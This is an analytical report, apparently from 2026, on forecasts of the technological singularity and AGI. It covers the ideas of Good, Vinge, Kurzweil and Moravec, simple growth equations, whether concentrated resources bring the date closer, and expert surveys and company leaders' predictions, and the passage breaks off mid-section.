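# When Will the Technological Singularity Come, and Do Concentrated Resources Bring It Closer?

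## What is the singularity, and what do its dates refer to?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually because of machine intelligence, becomes too fast for people to predict or control. Writers have predicted dates for it since the 1960s, and many people now argue that the money, computing power and research talent held by a few large AI companies bring it closer. That argument is hard to judge because the word "singularity" refers to several different events. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in the literature, most of which belong to three broad families, each with a well-known advocate.

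### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the argument about machines that improve machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

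The word "unquestionably" is too strong. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that such a machine could design better machines, but they identify two ways the explosion could still fail. Good ideas may become harder to find, so that each smarter machine makes a smaller improvement than the last. Or self-improvement may stall because it needs something that intelligence alone cannot supply, such as computing time for experiments.

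Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word and shifted its emphasis to the limits of forecasting. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued that once something more intelligent than people drives events, people can no longer predict what comes next. He listed four ways this could happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become intimately joined to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge also expected feedback similar to Good's, but he considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would be a glut of technical riches but no singularity.

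The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil sees the central event as a merger of human brain power with the power of computers. Kurzweil (2006) placed it in a future period when change comes so fast that it alters human life irreversibly. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his expectation that the merger will multiply human intelligence "a billion fold". He bases this on extending a long historical trend in which each generation of technology helps to build the next, so progress compounds.

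Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), pointed out that the modest versions of these claims support one another while the strong versions conflict. Anyone who extends today's curve of computer speed to 2099 assumes that forecasting still works after superhuman machines arrive, which contradicts Vinge, and that those machines will not make the curve steeper, which contradicts Good.

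One of these claims could come true without the others. People might gradually add computing power to their brains over many decades, as Kurzweil hopes, without any machine ever designing its successor. A medical treatment might produce a few people whose plans nobody else could anticipate, but the next improvement might be too hard even for them. In that case, Vinge would be right and Good wrong. Good's loop could also run inside AI laboratories while the rest of the economy changed little. Cunningham and colleagues include this last case in their model, where AI can improve quickly at the narrow work of optimising AI without improving as quickly at the broader tasks that have economic value.

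The famous dates refer to different events. Good's (before 2000) was for the first ultraintelligent machine, Vinge's (2005 to 2030) for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and Kurzweil's (2045) for the merger of human and machine intelligence.

### Fast growth and infinite growth

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, often because its value goes to infinity. Two equations show the conditions under which growth does this. Let x be the level of technology or machine ability, and x' the speed at which x rises.

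Suppose first that x' = x. The speed is proportional to the level, so the growth rate is constant and x grows exponentially. Starting from 1, the level after time t is e^t. It doubles about every 0.69 units of time and eventually passes any given number, but it is never infinite.

Suppose instead that x' = x². The growth rate, x'/x, then equals x, so it rises as the level rises. If x again starts at 1, the solution is x = 1/(1 − t). The level reaches 2 after half a unit of time, 4 after another quarter and 8 after another eighth. Infinitely many doublings occur before t = 1, where the formula has no finite value. At t = 0.99, the exponential curve is at about 2.7 and this one is at 100.

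A quantity's growth rate can keep rising without the quantity reaching infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that if x' = x log x and x starts above 1, the growth rate rises without limit but x is still finite at every date. Sandberg reads Kurzweil's model as growing in this way, faster than an exponential but never reaching infinity, which would mean that it has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

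A further obstacle, which smooth equations leave out, is that AI improves in rounds. A company designs a system, trains it, and then uses it to help design the next one. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff sketched how such rounds could add up to an explosion. Suppose digital researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster machines, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings are over within four years. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that this works only if the length of a round shrinks towards zero, and quickly enough. If a round can never take less than a week, for example, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and x stays finite however large the gain in each. According to the paper, rounds are highly unlikely to become arbitrarily short.

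Hardly anyone expects a real infinity. Sandberg compares the infinities in growth models to those in theories of gravity, which mark where the theory stops applying. The debate is about whether progress will feed on itself and speed up for a long time. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI systems are enough to make AI progress accelerate even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case where capabilities reach infinity in finite time. The looser and more common use, which is closer to Good's, covers any runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating rate.

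Whether AI is "growing exponentially" depends on the units used to measure it. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard score for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Nobody has settled which units are right for general intelligence.

### The milestones that forecasters date

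Forecasters now mostly predict when AI will reach milestones that are more testable than the singularity. Several of the definitions come from AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that uses the milestones abbreviated as SAR and TED-AI. The table lists the milestones roughly from easier to harder.

| Milestone | What it requires |
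|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches people across most intellectual work; exact definitions differ from source to source |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI can automate all white-collar work |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
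| Superintelligence | AI is far better than the best people in almost every field |

The order is debatable in places. SAR demands great skill but only in one field, so a system might satisfy a weak definition of AGI first. HLMI covers both manual and office work and requires a competitive cost, so a robot that repairs pipes perfectly at twice a plumber's wage does not qualify. An AI could therefore count as superintelligent in science and strategy some years before machines could clean hotel rooms at a competitive cost.

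AGI is the least clearly defined of the five. Many researchers take it to mean roughly human-level performance on most capabilities that benchmarks measure. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued instead that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system learns new capabilities, and a machine could do well by one standard and badly by the other. Two people who expect exactly the same developments can therefore give AGI dates twenty years apart because they define it differently.

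None of these milestones is itself a singularity. SAR comes closest to the trigger in Good's argument, since it is the stage at which machines become better than humans at designing machines. But reaching it would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues criticise the habit of treating full automation of AI research as sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration, because the gains from each round of improvement may still shrink.

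The single year in a headline forecast is usually a median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. For a survey, it may be the middle answer among the respondents. A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption holds. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 if governments do not slow AI down and a 10% chance if they do, and thinks a slowdown is 40% likely. Her conditional median, assuming no slowdown, falls before 2035. Her overall chance of AGI by 2035 is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 40%, so her unconditional median falls after 2035. A newspaper that prints the earlier date without its assumption misreports her forecast.

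### Size, growth and concentration of resources

The resources this report considers are capital, researchers and compute (computing power). The three kinds of compute are training compute, used to produce a model; experimental compute, used to try out new methods; and inference compute, used to run finished models, including models that help with research. A company with plenty of one kind can still run short of another. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time.

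Better algorithms can replace some of the hardware. Algorithmic efficiency rises as the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls. By one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

People who argue that resources bring the singularity closer often fail to distinguish between how large those resources are, how fast they grow and how few organisations hold them. Solomonoff's model shows the effect of size, because its yearly spending on AI never changes. The model measures time from when machines reach roughly human ability, and at that point computing power per dollar is doubling every four years. In Sandberg's worked figures, the model reaches its singularity in under 5 years at one level of spending, in about 11 years at a tenth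 of that level and in more than 21 years at a hundredth. Spending a hundred times as much therefore brings the date forward, but it shortens the wait by a factor of less than five, even though the model makes no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

Once we allow for that difficulty, the growth of research effort matters separately from its amount. Take x' = L√x, where L is the amount of research effort and the square root stands for diminishing returns. The growth rate of x is then L/√x. Doubling L immediately doubles the growth rate, but if L then stays fixed, the rate falls again as x rises. Effort has to keep growing to sustain it. This is the usual pattern outside AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that steady progress has required ever more research in industries as different as farming and semiconductors. A very large budget therefore doesn't prove that fast progress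 will last. A budget can also grow fast while remaining small, as when a small field doubles its spending every year.

Concentration appears in neither equation. If ten companies with equal amounts of compute merged, concentration would rise but the world's total compute would stay the same. If each company instead tripled its compute, the total would triple and concentration would not change. For concentration to change the date, one organisation would have to achieve more (or less) than ten could with the same compute or talent, or the prospect of dominance would have to attract investment that nobody would otherwise make. Either may be true, but market share figures cannot establish it.

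Sandberg distinguishes a local singularity, in which a single entity or small group pulls ahead of everyone else, from a global one, in which the whole economy advances together. The concentration of resources could matter a great deal to which of these is more likely, even if it doesn't change the date.

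## What dates have futurists published, and how did they reach them?

Most of the well-known dates for the singularity come from one method. The forecaster estimates how much computing a human brain does, projects when falling prices will make that much computing affordable, and assumes that suitable software will exist by then. I. J. Good, who gave the earliest date, did not use this method.

### Good, Moravec and Vinge

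In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He judged the odds without extrapolating from a trend. Good believed that designing such a machine would take a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both, and he spent most of the paper on a theory of how groups of neurons might handle meaning. He expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. His date therefore depended on how soon people would understand thinking, for which there is no measured trend to extrapolate.

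Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his predictions on hardware and revised his date several times, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). In the early 1970s he found his laboratory's mainframe far too slow for his work on stereoscopic computer vision. His adviser, John McCarthy, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs instead. Moravec estimated that the brain performs about a trillion operations a second, a million times the speed of the machines AI researchers then had. In 1974 he charted the price of a transistor, which had fallen a hundredfold each decade. He thought that engineers might connect a million of the new single-chip computers in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo Moon programme.

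Nobody started such a project. By the end of the 1970s, Moravec estimated that it would take about 20 years if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. By the mid-1980s he no longer expected that effort, so he asked when computers would become cheap enough without a special project. In *Mind Children* (1988) he answered 2020 or 2030, for a $10,000 computer doing 10 trillion operations a second. In a later book, *Robot*, he raised the requirement to 100 trillion operations a second and lowered the price to $1,000. His date was still about 2030, because the price of computing had fallen at an increasing rate during the 1990s.

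Moravec's date slipped from the mid-1980s to 2030, partly because he raised his estimate of how much computing the brain does, but mostly because he changed his assumption about who would pay. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) wrote that the largest supercomputers of the day were within a factor of a hundred of the power needed, and that their successors a decade later would have more than enough. But he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. Machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. The price must halve just over 14 times to fall from $20 million to $1,000. Moravec thought computer performance was then doubling every year, so on his figures a buyer willing to pay the supercomputer price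 would get the hardware about 14 years sooner than one who waited for the $1,000 price.

Moravec based his estimate of the brain's power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs roughly 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion. Moravec checked this figure against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. By his reckoning, its specialised chips did the work of a general computer with a thirtieth of the brain's power, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the agreement is weak support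 for the estimate.

Hardware trends can date machine intelligence only if software keeps up. Moravec argued that it does, because AI programs had tended to improve as quickly as researchers got faster computers. At a million instructions a second, a program could track a white line, and at a hundred million it could follow a road. These are good examples of limited computing power holding back perception, but they're less persuasive about reasoning, where McCarthy thought the obstacle lay.

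Vernor Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 depends heavily on the same work. He gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising success within the next thirty. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. That range, 2002 to 2032, is almost the same as Vinge's, so the two men's dates are not independent evidence.

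Some people at the workshop disagreed. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, so the gap could be as large as a factor of ten billion. At a doubling every 18 months, the pace Moravec reported for the 1980s, even the larger gap would close in about 50 years. But Vinge thought that in that case hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of increasingly complex chips, and the singularity might never come.

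Vinge also expected false starts in developing the software, so he thought superhuman machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. His window leaves little time for that delay. He assumed that rivalry would motivate the spending, arguing that the economic and military advantages of automation were so great that a country that banned the work would only ensure that someone else got there first.

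### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil built the same kind of extrapolation into a general theory of history. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes two feedback loops. In the first, each generation of technology compounds on the last. In the second, a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more resources, which raise the growth rate itself.

Kurzweil's main evidence is the computing speed that $1,000, in constant dollars, would buy across 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits contributed in turn. Kurzweil calls each a paradigm and accepts that each follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat. He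 expected Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a chip, to end no later than 2019, and three-dimensional circuits to take over. His law of accelerating returns is the claim that a new paradigm always arrives in time to keep the overall curve rising.

In Kurzweil's model, spending more on computing makes knowledge of how to build computers grow faster. Let W be this knowledge, V the computing speed that a dollar buys, and N the amount people spend on computing. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to N × V, the total computing power in use. If N stays constant, W grows exponentially. If N grows exponentially, then W = A·exp(k·e^(ct)), where A, k and c are constants. This is a double exponential, an exponential whose growth rate also rises exponentially.

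In this model, progress accelerates only if spending grows; a constant level, however high, is not enough. Permanently doubling N would still double the rate of progress permanently, because the equations don't account for ideas becoming harder to find. In an equation that does, such as x' = L√x, the boost fades.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil derives a double exponential a second way, without spending. In this version, knowledge grows faster because separate pieces of it become more useful as their number rises, much as a telephone network does when more people join. Because both derivations produce a curve of the same shape, a good fit to twentieth-century prices cannot establish that growing budgets caused the acceleration.

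### The calculation behind 2045

*The Singularity Is Near* contains Kurzweil's two most famous dates, 2029 for a computer that passes the Turing test and 2045 for the singularity. A computer passes the test if judges cannot tell its conversation from a person's. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the book's argument for 2045 page by page.

Kurzweil puts one brain at 10¹⁶ computations a second. He rounds the human population up to 10¹⁰, so all human brains together do 10²⁶. The book then estimates how much new computing power the world will add each year. A trillion dollars (10¹²) buys a billion (10⁹) lots of $1,000 each, which leads to these figures:

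| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Computations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| World spending on computing per year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Computations per second added each year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | Equal | A billion times as much |

The arithmetic is correct. On these figures, factories in the early 2030s would add as much computing power each year as all human brains combined. Kurzweil places the singularity later, when the yearly addition is a billion times larger, because he thinks the earlier amount would not expand human intelligence profoundly enough.

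The jump between the columns is less secure. The computing that $1,000 buys must double 30 times to grow a billionfold, and if those doublings run from about 2032 to 2045, each takes only five months. That calculation starts from the bottom of the book's range for the early 2030s, which is 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ computations a second added each year. Starting from the top leaves 20 doublings of about eight months each. Both rates are faster than the yearly doubling Kurzweil reported when he wrote the book, so the 2045 date requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. If it had stayed at a year, his threshold would fall between the early 2050s and the early 2060s.

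The appendix is not quite consistent with the main text either. By its formula, $1,000 buys the computing speed of one human brain in about 2023 and of all human brains in about 2049, some four years after the predicted singularity. In 2045 it buys roughly 10²⁴·⁴ computations a second, so a trillion dollars of spending that year would add about 25 million times the computing power of all human brains, well short of the main text's billion times.

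The main text and the appendix differ more on spending. According to the main text, the world was spending more than $10¹¹ a year on computing and would reach $10¹² by 2030. According to the appendix, spending was "already about one trillion dollars per year" in 2005. But a tenfold difference in spending equals only 3.3 doublings, or about one and a half to two years at five to eight months per doubling, so Kurzweil is right that his method tolerates large errors of this sort. The appendix also gives a higher estimate of the computation needed to simulate a brain, 10¹⁹ computations a second, which covers the detailed behaviour of every neuron. Under the appendix's formula, this thousandfold increase delays the $1,000 brain by less than nine years.

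Kurzweil's calculation uses total world spending, so the result is the same whether one company buys all the computers or a million companies share them. If the largest firm bought a quarter of each year's output, its purchases would reach that year's world total after two doublings, or 10 to 16 months. The calculation therefore gives no reason to think that concentration brings the date closer, although a larger total budget would bring it slightly closer.

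The weakest step in Kurzweil's calculation is the threshold of a billion times human capacity. AI Impacts points out that this might serve as an upper limit, since something drastic should have happened by then, but that Kurzweil does not explain why the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough. The same calculation would date the singularity more than ten years earlier if matching all human brains were enough, and it would give no date if no amount of hardware were enough without the right programs.

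Kurzweil accepted that hardware alone is not enough. He expected the programs to come from reverse engineering the brain, and he argued that this work was also advancing exponentially because the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year. Both are measures of data, and the neuroscientist David Linden objected that data about the brain may grow exponentially while insight grows only linearly. AI Impacts adds that Kurzweil never converts progress in software into years, so he does not show that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

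Kurzweil has kept both dates but changed what he predicts for them. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his current prediction for 2029, a machine that can "do everything that any human being can do", which is much more than holding a convincing conversation. He repeats 2045 in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), but in the passage that The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* quotes, he predicts that people will by then have extended their minds "many millions-fold", rather than the billion-fold he predicted earlier.

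### Son and Goertzel

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, dated the singularity to 2047. At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in February 2017, he predicted that a single computer chip would have an IQ of 10,000 within thirty years. He too was extrapolating the growth of computing power, but his use of IQ makes the forecast hard to interpret. IQ scores rank people against one another, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 10,000 lies 660 standard deviations above the average and corresponds to no ability that anyone could test. Son gave the approaching singularity as his reason for hurrying to raise what became SoftBank's Vision Fund of roughly $100 billion. The expected date helped attract that capital, but this does not show that capital can change the date.

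Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularize the term AGI, does make the date depend on money. In *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really, Really Try* (2014), he argues that a well-funded and concerted effort could reach the singularity about a decade after it begins, whatever the year. Moravec's Apollo estimate of 1974 also gave ten years from the start of such an effort.

Goertzel's approach suits the question about resources better than Kurzweil's because it treats the amount of deliberate effort as something people can choose, but it's much harder to check. If ten years pass without a singularity, a defender can always reply that nobody really tried. A single figure for a maximum effort also isn't enough to work out how sensitive the date is to funding. Funding would matter little if half the money still produced a singularity in eleven years, but a great deal if it took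 forty. Goertzel may still be right, but he was leading a research programme that needed funding, and his confidence that effort would solve the remaining problems was largely confidence in his own approach.

### The case against extrapolation

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged the 2045 date in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review*. They allow that a singularity might happen one day, but expect it to take a very long time. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argue that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must either understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. They argue that detailed understanding by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of neuroscience, which has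 barely begun to explain how the brain works.

They also gave a reason to expect progress to slow, which they called the "complexity brake". In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they observed that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation between neurons, so its structure gets harder to understand as researchers learn more. This is an example from neuroscience of ideas becoming harder to find.

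Within days, Kurzweil (2011) replied in *Kurzweil Responds* that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was parodying, since he cited only the essay from 2001. Kurzweil said he had written the book specifically to answer critics who claimed that software was "stuck in the mud" or the brain too complicated. His complaint about the citation is fair, but it doesn't support his date, and Allen and Greaves have the stronger argument. The book's answer on software is the argument from scanners and databases, and growth in data is compatible with a complexity brake.

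Kurzweil's stronger argument is that the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, he says that the genome contains the design and amounts to only 30 to 100 million bytes with its repetitions removed. That is smaller than many phone apps. The brain looks about a billion times more complex because a growing body applies the same instructions over and over, with random variation. If he is right, engineers would not need to catalogue every difference between neurons, and they could ignore some of what Allen and Greaves saw as growing complexity.

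This argument limits how long the design can be, but not how long people will take to work it out. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet centuries of study did not exhaust the game. A genome also needs a living cell and years of growth and experience to produce a brain, and the byte count includes none of these. Kurzweil has shown that the brain need not be hopelessly complicated, but that isn't enough to predict a date.

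Allen and Greaves were less convincing when they wrote that anything like Kurzweil's timeline would "absolutely require" faster progress in understanding every facet of the brain. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, answered that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Scanning a whole human brain in enough detail is itself very hard, so his route had no obvious date either. But his general point was sound, and it applies even more to building intelligence from scratch. Developers trained the language models of the 2020s on vast amounts of text without waiting for a finished theory of the brain. Like Allen and Greaves, Kurzweil tied the date too closely to neuroscience, because he considered copying the brain's design the most compelling way to get the software.

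The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected to the use of exponential curves. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. Growth that looks exponential usually turns out to be logistic, following an S-shaped curve that flattens near a ceiling. When a logistic process has reached 1% of its ceiling, it is still within about 1% of the matching exponential, so early data make the two almost impossible to tell apart.

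Modis also criticised the "knee" that Kurzweil sees in his graphs, where slow growth seems to become explosive. Modis is right, because an exponential curve has no special bend, and the apparent one moves if the vertical scale changes. He thought that if computing were following a logistic curve, a quantity at the knee would grow only another 100-fold, or fewer than seven doublings. Kurzweil's calculation needs at least 20 doublings between the early 2030s and 2045 alone.

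But Kurzweil already accepts that each technology flattens out, and his claim is about what happens when another replaces it. Oil production in the United States, one of Modis's own examples, peaked in 1970 and declined for decades, as one would expect from a logistic curve. Then new drilling methods opened up shale deposits, and by 2018 production had passed the old record. The industry as a whole could grow past the limit of one method. The example is also a problem for Kurzweil, because the replacement took almost forty years to arrive. In computing, new paradigms had taken over without a long gap, but that had happened only four times when he wrote, too few to justify calling it a law. If the next handover came ten years late, it would push 2045 back by about as much.

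## What dates are experts and company leaders giving in 2026?

The dates people gave in 2026 range from "already begun" to the end of the century. The table lists them in the order people gave them, because several forecasters moved their dates by years within a few months.

| Who | When | Milestone | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | Science continues undisrupted |
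| Same survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2098 | Same |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a company goal | None stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | January 2026 | AI does most software engineering | Within 6 to 12 months | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts | April to May 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | 80% before 2100; median year 2050 | The median assumes AGI before 2100 |
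| Same panel, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; median year 2047 | Same |
| Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | AGI, loosely defined | 22% say it exists; another 44% expect it within five years | None stated |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | None stated |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | October 2026 | The singularity | Already begun | None |
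| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Same group | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Same |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | November 2026 | AI smarter than people | Possibly within 10 years | None stated |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year | Development continues at its current pace |
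| Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer | November 2026 | Superintelligence | "Arriving"; no year given | None stated |

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers much the same questions since 2016. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, lists four waves in AI Impacts' *FAQ*: 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, describes the latest. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at one of five AI conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the results came out 21 months later, in September 2026.

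AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from 2,778 researchers. Its main question was when high-level machine intelligence, the every-task milestone, would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Each respondent gave several estimates, such as the years by which the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. AI Impacts fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The headline year is when the average curve reaches 50%.

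AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation. The earlier figures for both questions come from *SSC Journal Club* (2017), a Slate Star Codex blog post on the first wave, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 wave.

| Wave | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2062 | 2139 | 77 years |
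| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These answers cannot both be right. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. The occupation date should therefore be no later than the task date, yet in every wave it is at least half a century later. Slate Star Codex explains that the organisers asked both questions to test whether the wording mattered, and that the effect was so strong that it is hard to believe the experts have a firm opinion.

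*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, understates the contradiction. The AI Impacts task question requires machines to beat people at every task, but the review describes it as asking when machines could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A long gap before the full automation of labour would make sense if the question used that weaker wording.

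Nobody has established why the gap is so large. In the 2016 wave, researchers put the automation of AI research about 80 years away, later than anything else on a long list that included writing a bestseller. Yet they put the automation of every task, which includes AI research, about 45 years away. Slate Star Codex suggests that they knew the difficulties of their own job in detail and pictured other people's jobs vaguely. The same difference in detail could explain the later dates for occupations, since thinking about a whole job brings to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

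AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the questions instead of choosing between them. For the 2023 answers, it recommends reporting a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. These two dates are harder to quote than a single year, but they are closer to what the researchers collectively believed.

The trend is more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts kept the questions almost the same. Since 2022, both dates have moved earlier in every wave. Portfolio reports that the sample probably contains too few people from frontier developers, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. People who are optimistic about AI may also be more likely to go into AI research. These two biases would shift the dates in opposite directions, and their sizes are unknown.

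### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also asks the same questions of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the institute published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

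Its unusually exact definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

The institute asked panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists, rather than asking directly when it would exist. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

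Without that assumption, the median date is around 2057 or 2058, about seven years later. This comes from multiplying the experts' figures together, which gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It is only an approximation, because the medians for the separate questions may come from different people.

A newer but much smaller poll points to earlier dates. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, loosely defines AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. On that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in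 three to five years. The middle answer is therefore between two and five years away, or roughly 2028 to 2031.

This poll deserves far less weight than the two larger surveys because it had so few respondents that 22.3% is only 23 people. Just over half the researchers thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while about two-thirds thought it had arrived or would arrive within five years. At least 18% must have believed both, so some researchers who consider current methods insufficient still don't expect a long wait.

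### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and sets off an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, and still see a 50% chance that the event comes after 2032.

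By January 2026 the group had moved its forecasts later. It then expected AI to write code autonomously in the early 2030s and forecast superintelligence in 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on an article in The Guardian. In February the group judged that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace in its scenario. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the group's resulting range for AGI was 2029 to 2032.

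In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's dates had become only slightly earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expects the earliest dates, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. His colleague Eli Lifland's median was about 2030.

Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) replaced this forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They wrote that all of them now expected SAR to arrive in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their biggest reason was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic.

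The authors reached the new date by several routes:

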